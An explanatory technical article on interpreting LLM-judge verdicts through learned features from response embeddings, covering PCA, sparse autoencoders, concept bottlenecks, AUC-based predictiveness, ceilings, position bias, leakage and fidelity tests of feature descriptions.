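# Interpretability and predictiveness in explanations of AI judges: how each is measured and how they trade off

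## How a judge's verdicts are explained by learned features

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to decide which of two responses to a prompt is better, or to rate a single response. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they sought a substitute for human ratings of chatbot answers, which were slow and expensive to collect. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. Developers now use judges for benchmarking, alignment and reward modelling (building the scoring models that steer another model's training), according to *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). Judges are attractive mostly for their price, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, put at orders of magnitude below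 that of a human annotator.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a prompt and two responses, A and B, and returns a verdict. The "vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, only has to output the label of the response it prefers, though some other judges may declare a tie or write out their reasons. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) gave the vanilla judge's prompt to three models (gpt-5.1, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview) on 27,734 pairs of responses, so each verdict to be explained was an A or a B.

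Anyone who relies on a judge's verdicts has a reason to ask what drives them. If a judge favours confident answers, a leaderboard built on its verdicts partly ranks models by confidence, and a model trained on those verdicts may learn to sound confident. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same tools to study human raters' choices, and notes that training can pick up any signal that predicts those choices, including one that nobody intended.

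Asking the judge for its reasons is of limited help, because its explanation may leave out what decided the verdict. Zheng and colleagues counted written explanations among the advantages of LLM judges, but their paper also shows this problem. GPT-4 judged an answer from GPT-3.5 to be more detailed and superior when that answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 favoured the other answer, so its verdict depended on the order of presentation even though its explanation had cited detail.

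### Suspected and unsuspected biases

Most work on judges tests for a bias that researchers already suspect. Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever response is in a particular slot, and verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer responses whatever their quality. To test for either, a researcher varies the suspected property and checks how the verdicts change. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way. The small model Qwen 3 8B favoured one slot about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured each slot almost equally. Verbosity bias seemed to have nearly vanished, since the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge.

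Xu and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-4o-mini, one of the same models. They wrote pairs of answers with equal content and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to one of them. The model chose the elaborated answer every time, but padding an answer with obvious filler counted against it. I don't think the two studies contradict each other, since Xu and colleagues held the content fixed, while the other study correlates raw length with verdicts on ordinary pairs. Their results do suggest that the model was responding to something closer to how substantial an answer sounds than to its length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that when one answer in a pair has been expanded, some model families favour the longer answer, while Claude favours the shorter.

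A test of this kind can only find biases its designer thought to name, so several groups have tried to automate the discovery of biases nobody suspected. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases. A second "teacher" model rewrites the worse answers to exhibit them, reads the judge's explanations of its resulting mistakes, and proposes new biases. The researchers keep those that raise the judge's error rate on separate test data. Across seven fairly small open models, this yielded between 14 and 48 biases per model, including a preference for novelty. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) instead has a model describe how the two items in each pair differ, then combines thousands of these descriptions statistically.

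Both methods depend on a language model describing the right property at the start. Wedgwood and colleagues, adapting the method of Movva and colleagues, first learn numerical features from the responses and then look for words to describe them.

### One pair through the pipeline

In an invented example, a user writes that a flatmate never does the washing-up and asks what to do. The judge picks Response A, a numbered list that proposes a written rota, a fixed evening to talk and a small fine for missed turns. The rejected Response B expresses sympathy, suggests that the flatmate may be under strain, and recommends patience.

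The first step is to embed both responses, which means turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Movva and Wedgwood both use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers per text. Nobody can read a single one of these numbers as "contains a list" or "is kind". *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that each concept is typically spread over many of the numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts.

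Next comes a subtraction:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

Both responses are about dirty dishes, so much of what they share should cancel, leaving mostly the difference between a set of rules and a paragraph of sympathy. The formula does not include the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that including it did not help predict people's choices, perhaps because a response usually shows what the user asked for.

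The difference still consists of 1,536 numbers that people can't interpret, so the third step turns it into a short list of features. Wedgwood and colleagues use 32. Each feature is meant to capture one way in which the two responses differ, and its numerical value for a given pair is called its activation.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** is the older way to get them. It finds the direction $v_1$ along which the differences in the whole dataset vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on up to $v_{32}$. After centring the data, the activation of feature $j$ is

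$$z_j = v_j \cdot e_\Delta$$

This procedure does not push feature values to zero, so the flatmate pair will have nonzero values on almost all 32 features, even though a person would describe the difference between the responses in three or four phrases.

**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** builds that intuition in. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns the difference into $M$ activations and keeps only the largest, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the difference from those few:

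$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e\, e_\Delta + b_e), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_d\, z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to bring $\hat{e}_\Delta$ close to $e_\Delta$. Movva and colleagues use $M = 32$ features, with an average of $K = 4$ active per pair. The average is taken over a batch, so two responses that differ in many ways may use six features and a more similar pair only two.

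An $M$ of 32 is very small for this field. O'Neill and colleagues, who were among the first to apply SAEs to text embeddings, focused on SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 features for scientific abstracts. Movva and colleagues found that increasing $M$, or the number of features active per pair, made the features more redundant and harder to interpret while barely improving prediction. They think this is because two LLM responses to the same prompt differ in only a few ways, and they add that a more varied dataset may need a larger $M$.

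Movva and colleagues also adapted the SAE to pairs by letting activations keep their sign. An ordinary SAE often sets negative activations to zero, which is harmless when a feature means "this text mentions galaxies". For a pair, this loses information, because zero could mean either that neither response has the property or that B has more of it. In practice, such SAEs learned the same concept twice, once for each response. With signed activations, a positive value means that A has more of the property, a negative value means that B does, and zero means that the feature plays no part in the pair. Suppose the flatmate pair has activations of +1.8, −0.9, +0.6 and −0.4 on four features, and zero on the other 28.

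To describe each feature in words, Wedgwood and colleagues show a language model the five pairs with the largest activations, positive or negative, and ask what difference they have in common. Another model then checks whether the description matches the activations on new pairs, a quality known as fidelity. Suppose the +1.8 feature has one of the descriptions they obtained, "focuses on concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", and the other three features are expressions of sympathy, numbered lists and hedged advice.

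The last step relates the features to the verdict, usually by **logistic regression**. It gives each feature a weight $\beta_j$, adds up the weighted activations and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j z_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 0$, the sum for the flatmate pair is 0.83, which gives response A a 70% chance of being chosen. In a real analysis, the weights come from fitting the formula to thousands of verdicts. The constant $\alpha$ can account for a judge's general preference for the first or second response. This is useful because claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the second response 61% of the time, even though Wedgwood and colleagues had randomized the order. To study one feature at a time, Movva and colleagues keep only that feature in the formula and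 add the difference in word count, so that a preference for longer responses is not mistaken for a preference for lists, for example.

### Using the verdicts to shape the features

PCA and the SAE, as described so far, are unsupervised. They learn from the texts alone and would produce the same features whichever response the judge had chosen. There are two ways to take the verdicts into account.

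**Lasso** is the lighter touch. It is a regression that looks for weights minimising

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The second term adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight, so a feature that doesn't improve the prediction enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. Wedgwood and colleagues train a larger SAE with 128 features and use Lasso to select the 32 that best predict a given judge's verdicts. The verdicts affect which features are selected, but not what each one measures.

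**A concept bottleneck** gives the verdicts far more influence. It is a narrow layer near the end of a neural network that every prediction must pass through. In the version of Wedgwood and colleagues, the network takes the embeddings of the prompt $p$ and one response $r$, boils them down to 32 numbers $c(p, r)$, and computes a score from those numbers alone:

$$s(p,r) = w \cdot c(p,r) + b, \qquad \Pr(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(s(p,r_A) - s(p,r_B)\big)$$

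The whole network is trained to predict the judge. Unlike PCA, the layers before the bottleneck can transform the embedding nonlinearly, but the information used for prediction has to fit into the bottleneck's 32 numbers. Training doesn't require any of these numbers to correspond to something a person could name. After training, Wedgwood and colleagues run PCA or an SAE on the bottleneck layer and try to describe the resulting features.

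### Measurable and expressed preferences

A feature can describe the responses accurately and still be unrelated to the verdict. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the properties on which its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the properties that predict which response wins. If the two responses in every pair were both secular in outlook or both traditional, no one could tell from the data which outlook the raters preferred, even if their preference was strong.

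The preferences a dataset can measure depend on how its responses were generated. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, participants were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed largely in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

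A measurable difference between two responses may have little effect on which one is chosen. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances distinguished the responses in 12% of pairs but changed the predicted win rate by only one percentage point. In data from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, refusing the request appeared in 16% of pairs and lowered the win rate by 31 points. A feature's effect can also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

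Unsupervised features describe the responses, so the same set can explain the verdicts of several LLM judges and of human raters, with only the weights refitted for each. If two judges have different weights on "gives concrete rules", the difference comes from the judges, since both read the same texts.

A judge's expressed preference may reflect quality rather than bias. If a judge tends to choose answers with numbered lists, it may favor the format itself, or those answers may be better. Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In their model, each response has a hidden quality $\theta$, and a presentation property $x$ adds a bonus $cx$. Raising each response's $\theta$ by $\delta x$ and lowering $c$ by $\delta$ leaves the predicted probability of every verdict unchanged. Separating quality from bias requires additional data, such as trusted labels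 or the same content written in both styles.

### Two demands on a feature set

People want a set of features to predict the judge's verdicts on new pairs, and they want to be able to say what each feature means. It is easy to meet the first requirement alone. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model, a neural network that scores responses directly, to predict human choices. It was their best predictor, but it didn't show why one response beat another. Someone using such a model could forecast that the judge will pick the response with the rota over the sympathetic one without learning whether the rules, the list or the fine made the difference.

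Readable features, by contrast, miss some of the information that predicts a verdict. Averaged over their datasets, the SAE features of Movva and colleagues achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the raw embeddings' improvement. That is a good result for about four active features per pair, but it still falls a third short of the reward model's improvement. For the flatmate pair, all four descriptions could be accurate and the judge might still have chosen A because of the fine, which none of them mentions.

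## Measuring how well features predict the judge

Wedgwood et al. and Movva et al. both measure predictiveness with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC, or AUC). The curve plots the share of positive cases a model correctly identifies against the share of negative cases it wrongly labels positive, as the model's cut-off changes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives response B a higher score in a random pair where the judge chose B than in a random pair where the judge chose A.

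Suppose a model has predicted B's chance of winning on five pairs. On the three pairs where the judge chose B, it predicted 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and on the two where the judge chose A, it predicted 0.5 and 0.2. Matching each of the three scores with each of the two gives six comparisons. Five are in the right order and only 0.4 against 0.5 is wrong, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. Ties earn half credit, so with $C$ comparisons in the right order, $D$ in the wrong order and $T$ tied,

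$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{C + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{C + D + T}$$

### What the AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave the AUC at 0.83 but put every score below 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would then predict A for every pair and be right on two of the five. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns that a high AUC does not guarantee high accuracy once a cut-off has to be chosen.

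The AUC is also blind to calibration, which is whether the responses given a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Log loss is sensitive to it. For each pair, log loss takes the probability that the model gave to the verdict that actually occurred, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The original five scores have a log loss of 0.49. The halved scores have a log loss of 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time.

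Log loss also depends on the size of a mistake, and *RCProb* (2026) notes that the penalty is large when a model gives a very low probability to the actual outcome. If the pair that scored 0.4 had scored 0.21, the model would have been much more confident in the wrong answer. That pair's contribution to the log loss would rise from 0.92 to 1.56, while the AUC would not change.

I expect these blind spots to do little harm when comparing feature sets, and AUC has an advantage over accuracy. Always guessing "B" would be right about 61% of the time for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 53% of the time for gpt-5.1, but would have an AUC of 0.5 for both. *PredictaBoard* (2025) recommends AUC for comparisons where the balance of positive and negative cases differs. Log loss is also worth checking when the fitted model's probabilities are used, as they are for the Δ win-rate.

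### The protocol and its simple classifier

Wedgwood and colleagues use the same procedure for every method. They take the values of all 32 features on each pair, drop pairs without a valid verdict, and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They fit a logistic regression to the training pairs and report its AUC on the test pairs, which make up about 5,500 of the 27,734. The 32 features include some that nobody managed to describe, so the AUC measures how well the feature values predict the judge's verdicts, which may be better than a reader could predict them from the descriptions.

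The regression has an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_j \beta_j^2$ to the prediction error. This penalty shrinks the weights, which makes the model less likely to fit noise in the training data, but unlike Lasso's penalty it doesn't drop any features. It shrinks the contributions of features with small activations most, since they need larger weights to have the same effect. Putting all features on a common scale first would prevent this, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't describe doing so. With about 22,000 training pairs, the uneven shrinkage probably matters little.

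Logistic regression bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's contribution is visible. A more flexible classifier would often predict better, but it would be hard to tell whether the accuracy came from the features or the classifier. A large network, for example, might predict a preference from features that are individually useless as explanations.

However, the AUC can understate how well a feature predicts the judge, because logistic regression gives each feature a single weight. If a judge rewards numbered lists in practical advice and penalizes them in messages of condolence, the two effects would largely cancel. The test also favors some features over others. Wedgwood and colleagues trained their concept bottleneck to feed a linear output layer, so its 32 numbers already suit a linear classifier, whereas nothing in the training of PCA or an unsupervised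 SAE encourages this.

### Gain relative to a ceiling

An AUC of 0.70 might be poor for one set of verdicts and nearly perfect for another, depending on how predictable the verdicts are. The normalised gain takes this into account:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5}{\text{ceiling} - 0.5}$$

The normalized score is 0 for guessing, which has an AUC of 0.50, and 1 for features that predict as well as possible. If the highest possible AUC is 0.80, features with an AUC of 0.70 score two thirds, because they achieve 0.20 of the possible 0.30 gain.

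In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed the same idea for theories of human behaviour. A theory's "completeness" is its reduction in error divided by the largest reduction possible. A leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38, because most of that error was unpredictable from the information available. Their best model of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete.

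*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that ranking pairs by the true probability that B wins gives the highest possible expected AUC, provided the outcomes of different pairs are independent. That AUC is the ceiling, but nobody knows the true probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate theirs with a lookup table, which works when the same situation recurs many times. Two long responses to a prompt usually occur together only once, so researchers train the strongest predictor they can and use its AUC in place of the ceiling.

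The ceiling matters less when comparing two feature sets that predict the same verdicts, because it appears in both normalised gains and cancels when one is divided by the other. It matters a great deal when comparing judges or datasets, or when deciding whether much predictive signal remains to be found.

### How close SAE features come on human choices

Movva and colleagues estimated the ceiling for predicting human choices by fine-tuning a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. The table compares the AUCs of this reward model, a linear classifier on the raw embedding differences, and the 32 SAE features. The last column shows the normalised gain of the SAE features, with the reward model as the ceiling.

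| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | SAE features | SAE share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the average gains (0.172 / 0.266) gives 65% instead, because that method puts more weight on datasets where the reward model did well. The difference is small compared with the spread between datasets.

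A high share doesn't always mean a high AUC. The SAE features predicted choices slightly better on Reddit than on LMArena, but their share of the gain was 65% on Reddit and 93% on LMArena. The reward model did worse on LMArena than on any other dataset, so the gain used to calculate the share was smaller there.

On HH-RLHF, the SAE accounts for only part of the shortfall. The AUC falls by 0.142 between the reward model and the embeddings, and by another 0.060 between the embeddings and the SAE features. A better way of turning embedding differences into features could recover only the second loss. Some of the missing information may be in the prompt, which the reward model takes as input and the embedding difference leaves out. When Movva and colleagues added prompt-response interaction terms, the embeddings' AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. They suspect that the remaining gap partly reflects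 whether a response is correct for its prompt.

### Why a reward model only estimates the ceiling

A reward model can fall short of the true ceiling because it had too little data, too little capacity or a poor training recipe, and the normalised gain is then too high. Movva and colleagues checked capacity by also training an 8B model. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, it reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the 3B model. That suggests size was not limiting accuracy, but both models came from the Llama family and were trained on the same labels, so they could share other weaknesses.

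Scores above 0.789 may be possible on HH-RLHF. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the dataset, and all scored below 0.74 when they used the text alone. With response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and the similarity between prompt and response added, the best model reached 0.84. Oprea and Bâra prepared the data differently from Movva and colleagues, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they give an idea of how much the choice of ceiling matters. The SAE features' AUC of 0.587 would represent 36% of the possible gain over chance with a ceiling of 0.74, 30% with 0.789 and 26% with 0.84.

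An estimated ceiling can also be inaccurate when it comes from the same noisy labels as the final score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with this by splitting each text's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the classifier. A classifier that clearly beats the ceiling then signals a mistake, such as test labels leaking into training or a ceiling set too low. Researchers could do the same for an LLM judge by running it repeatedly on each pair, then using half the verdicts for the ceiling and half for the score.

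### A judge's inconsistency lowers the ceiling

If a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair, no description of the responses can predict every verdict. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If A and B win equally often and each verdict has a 10% chance of reversing the judge's usual one, even features that perfectly predict the usual verdict would have an AUC of only 0.90.

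Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, since a judge can favour the same slot every time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, although its verdicts were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the slots. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, reports that qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when asked again in the same order and 60.9% when the order changed.

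A simple model shows what claude-sonnet-4.5's pull towards the second response, B, could do to the AUC in the data of Wedgwood and colleagues, where B won 61.2% of its verdicts. Suppose a share $q$ of verdicts goes to B whatever the responses contain, and the judge decides the rest purely on content. Because the order was random, the content should favour B in half of the pairs. B's overall share is then

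$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2} = 0.612$$

which makes $q$ about 0.22.

Now imagine a perfect content score with two values, "B is better" and "A is better". In 1,000 pairs, 500 favour B and all of them go to B. Of the 500 that favour A, 388 go to A and 112 go to B because of its position. When one of the 500 is compared with one of the 388, the score ranks them correctly. When one of the 112 is compared with one of the 388, both have the value "A is better", so the comparison is a tie and earns half credit. The AUC is therefore $(500 + 56)/612$, or in general

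$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1+q}\right) \approx 0.91$$

An AUC of 0.70 is 49% of the possible gain over chance with this ceiling, compared with 40% with a ceiling of 1. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.97 for gpt-5.1, which chose B 53.1% of the time, and 0.98 for gemini-3-flash-preview, which chose B 52.1% of the time.

The figure of 0.91 depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that position only helps B. The 61.2% reflects the net pull towards B, since pulls in opposite directions would partly cancel. If 10% of verdicts always went to A and 32.4% always went to B, B would still win 61.2% of the time, but the ceiling would fall to 0.80. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows both one-way and two-way pulls in comparisons of summaries. Among 908 cases where the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, it chose the second slot both times in 794 and the first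 slot both times in one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 cases, and it chose the second slot both times in 68 and the first slot both times in 38. The Haiku result makes a one-way pull plausible for claude-sonnet-4.5, but it is only indirect evidence because Haiku is a smaller model from the same family.

The other assumption is that position bias does not depend on content. According to work reviewed in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), position bias is concentrated on close pairs. This would raise the ceiling for a score that also measures how much better one response is. In the extreme case, the 112 pairs that went to B because of its position would be exactly the ones where A was only slightly better. A graded score would rank them above the other 388, and the AUC could reach 1 despite the bias. The true ceiling for claude-sonnet-4.5 could therefore be higher or lower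 than 0.91, and we can't tell which from the share of verdicts for B.

### Judging each pair in both orders

The remedy is to ask the judge for every verdict twice, swapping the responses the second time. Recent judges still need this check. *LLMAdBench* (2026) swapped the order for eight judges of responses containing advertisements. The average error was 31.4%, and the most stable judge's was 24.4%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three smaller models were inconsistent on 25% to 76% of pairs.

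For claude-sonnet-4.5, the share of pairs where the second slot wins both times should exceed the share where the first slot wins both times by about 22 percentage points. Reporting the two shares separately would show whether position bias runs in one direction or both. Comparing the reversed pairs with the rest would show whether the reversed pairs are mostly close calls.

Zheng and colleagues handled reversals by keeping a winner only when both orders agreed. This removes unstable verdicts but shrinks the dataset, and *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* found that the least consistent judge lost the most data. If the discarded pairs are the close ones, the AUC will rise partly because the test has become easier.

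Keeping both verdicts avoids that problem and lets the regression estimate the effect of position directly. Both versions of a pair must then go into the same part of the split, because they are nearly mirror images and training on one would reveal the answer to the other. The main drawback is that this doubles the number of judge calls, adding 27,734 per judge for the dataset of Wedgwood and colleagues. I think the extra calls are worthwhile in any study that compares AUCs between judges, because otherwise a judge might seem less predictable only because it is less consistent.

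### Uncertainty and leakage

Even with a fixed judge, the AUC depends on which pairs are in the test set. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.65 on about 5,500 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.014. Wedgwood and colleagues report AUCs to two decimal places without intervals, and some of their methods differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, because the methods are tested on the same pairs and an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. It draws a new sample of test pairs with replacement, computes both AUCs on that sample, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Arnaudo and colleagues found that one of their feature sets beat another by an average of 3.6 accuracy points, with a paired 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.4. Such an interval still treats the features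 as fixed. Repeating the whole analysis with new random seeds and splits would also capture the variation from training them.

Leakage is a more serious concern for supervised features, because more test pairs won't remove it. Wedgwood and colleagues train their bottleneck network on 80% of the pairs, with the judge's verdicts. They measure predictiveness with a logistic regression that has its own 80/20 split, and they don't report whether the two splits match. If the splits were independent, about 80% of the regression's test pairs would have been in the network's training data. Any verdicts the network had memorised could then show up in its features and inflate the AUC. Unsupervised features can't leak verdicts this way, so leakage would favour the supervised methods in a comparison.

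Matching the splits would remove most, but not all, of the risk. Wedgwood and colleagues stop training the network when its loss on held-out pairs no longer improves, but they describe only a training part and a test part. If they used the test part to decide when to stop, it has already influenced the features. Lasso has the same problem if it selects features using verdicts from the test pairs.

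The size of any leak is unknown. The network has strong safeguards against memorisation, including randomly switching off half of its hidden units during training. The highest AUC in the comparison, 0.84, is not suspiciously close to 1. A cleaner design would set aside one group of pairs before training, use a second group to decide when to stop training and which features to keep, and then compute every method's AUC once on the first group.

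## Measuring whether features can be understood

A feature can help predict verdicts even if nobody can say what it measures, so researchers need a separate test of whether it can be understood. Movva et al. and Wedgwood et al. use language models to describe the features and check the descriptions, because people would have to read thousands of pairs to do this for 32 features.

### One feature through the test

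A language model (gpt-5.1 for Wedgwood, gpt-5 for Movva) first describes a feature, such as the one with an activation of +1.8 on the flatmate pair, from five pairs on which the feature is strongly active. In Wedgwood's version, the description always refers to response A, so "gives concrete rules" should fit A when the activation is positive and B when it is negative.

A second model, gpt-5-mini in both studies, acts as the grader. It receives the description and a pair that was not among the five examples, without the pair's activation. It answers "A", "B" or "Neither", depending on which response shows the property more strongly. Wedgwood's prompt instructs it to answer "Neither" only when it can't decide between A and B. If the description is good, the grader's answers should match the signs of the activations.

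Movva and colleagues code the answers as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. They define fidelity as the Pearson correlation between these numbers and the activations. With $z_i$ for the feature's activation on pair $i$ and $g_i$ for the grader's answer,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2 \, \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

Suppose the activations on six test pairs are 1.8, 1.2, 0.3, −0.4, −1.0 and −1.9, and the grader answers A, A, Neither, A, B, B. The fidelity is 0.81. Even if the grader had picked the right response every time, the fidelity would have been only 0.87, because the activations also reflect how much more of the property one response has, and the grader's answers don't.

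Correlation is a good way to score descriptions of single units in neural networks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether each of 18 scores gets worse when the labels miss some correct cases or include extra ones. Correlation and four other scores passed both tests, but recall and AUC, which are popular, did not. Recall is the share of a unit's active cases that the description covers, so a description as broad as "contains text" would get a perfect score.

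### What a pass requires

Even a useless description will sometimes correlate with the activations by luck. If the cut-off were p < 0.05, a set of 32 useless descriptions would produce 1.6 false passes on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{32} \approx 0.0016$$

This keeps the chance of even one false pass in the whole set at or below 5%.

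Movva and colleagues apply this cut-off to the Pearson correlation. Wedgwood and colleagues use a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the grader's answers among the pairs and counts how often the shuffled answers match the activations as closely as the real ones do. They measure interpretability by the number of features, out of 32, that pass.

The correlation needed to pass depends on the number of test pairs, $n$. For a Pearson correlation $r$, the test statistic is

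$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and a p-value of 0.0016 corresponds to a $t$ of about 3.2. Solving for $r$ gives 0.31 with Wedgwood's 100 pairs and 0.18 with Movva's 300. Squaring those numbers gives the share of the variance in the activations that the grader's answers account for, which is about 10% and 3%. The figure for Wedgwood assumes that their permutation test measures association in much the same way as a correlation.

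The correlation may be easier to picture as a share of right answers. If all activations were the same size, half of them were positive, and the grader always picked A or B, the correlation would be $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of answers that are right. A correlation of 0.31 would then need 66 right answers out of 100, compared with 50 from guessing, so the description could pass while being wrong on about a third of the pairs. With 300 pairs, 59% right answers would be enough.

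So a pass shows that a description is better than nothing, which is much weaker than showing it is complete. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description will rarely capture everything a feature responds to. They treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend looking at pairs with a range of activations.

Many descriptions may far exceed the threshold, but the count can't show this because correlations of 0.32 and 0.90 both add one to it. Chance also affects whether descriptions near the threshold are counted. With 100 test pairs, a description with a true correlation of 0.4 would miss the threshold about one time in six.

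Failures are also ambiguous, because high fidelity requires an interpretable feature, a good description and a reliable grader, as Movva and colleagues point out. For example, a clear feature might fail because its five example pairs all happened to be about food, and the first model described that topic instead of the feature.

To reduce this risk, Movva and colleagues draw five different sets of examples for each feature, get a description from each set, and keep the one with the highest fidelity. But this gives a meaningless feature five chances to pass. They correct for the number of features but not for the number of descriptions, and they appear to use the same 300 pairs to choose the best description and to test it. If so, the chance of at least one false pass among 32 meaningless features could be as high as 25%. Correcting for all 160 descriptions would solve this and raise the required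 correlation only from 0.18 to about 0.21.

### Why strong activations make the test easier

| | Movva and colleagues | Wedgwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Example pairs | Five from the top 5% of the feature's values | The five largest activations, positive or negative |
| Descriptions per feature | Five, keeping the best | One |
| Test pairs | 300 random pairs with nonzero activation | 100 pairs with large activations |
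| Significance test | Pearson correlation | Permutation test |
| Correlation needed to pass | About 0.18 | About 0.31 |

Wedgwood's threshold is higher, but their test may well be easier because it uses only pairs with large activations. A description that has a correlation of just 0.15 with a feature across all pairs, which is about 2% of the variance, would usually fail on 300 random pairs. Now suppose the test uses 100 pairs from the 5% with the largest activations in either direction. If the activations and the property are both normally distributed, the correlation in this group would be about 0.34, and the same description would pass more often than not. It would do better only because the activations are more spread out in this group, which makes a weak relationship easier to distinguish from noise.

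Strong activations are preferable for testing a description because when an activation is close to zero, the two responses barely differ on the feature, and even a careful grader may have to guess. However, the regression that predicts the verdicts also uses weak activations, and a description tested only on strong activations may not apply to weak ones.

This is a bigger concern for PCA than for an SAE. A PCA feature is nonzero on almost all of Wedgwood's 27,734 pairs, often with small values. In an SAE with four of its 32 features active per pair, the average feature is nonzero on only an eighth of the pairs, or about 3,500, so the 100 test pairs leave out much more of what a PCA feature does. Testing every method on random nonzero pairs would remove the advantage of picking extremes. Reporting fidelity separately for weak and strong activations would show where each description stops working.

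### When the property is present but the feature is off

Movva's test leaves out pairs where the feature is zero, and Wedgwood's focus on large activations has the same effect in practice. Suppose a feature described as "uses numbered lists" is active on 12% of pairs, but in 30% of pairs only one response has a numbered list. The description could have high fidelity on the 12% even though the feature misses most of the differences in list use. Anyone who took the feature's effect on the verdict to be the effect of numbered lists would be generalising from an unusual subset.

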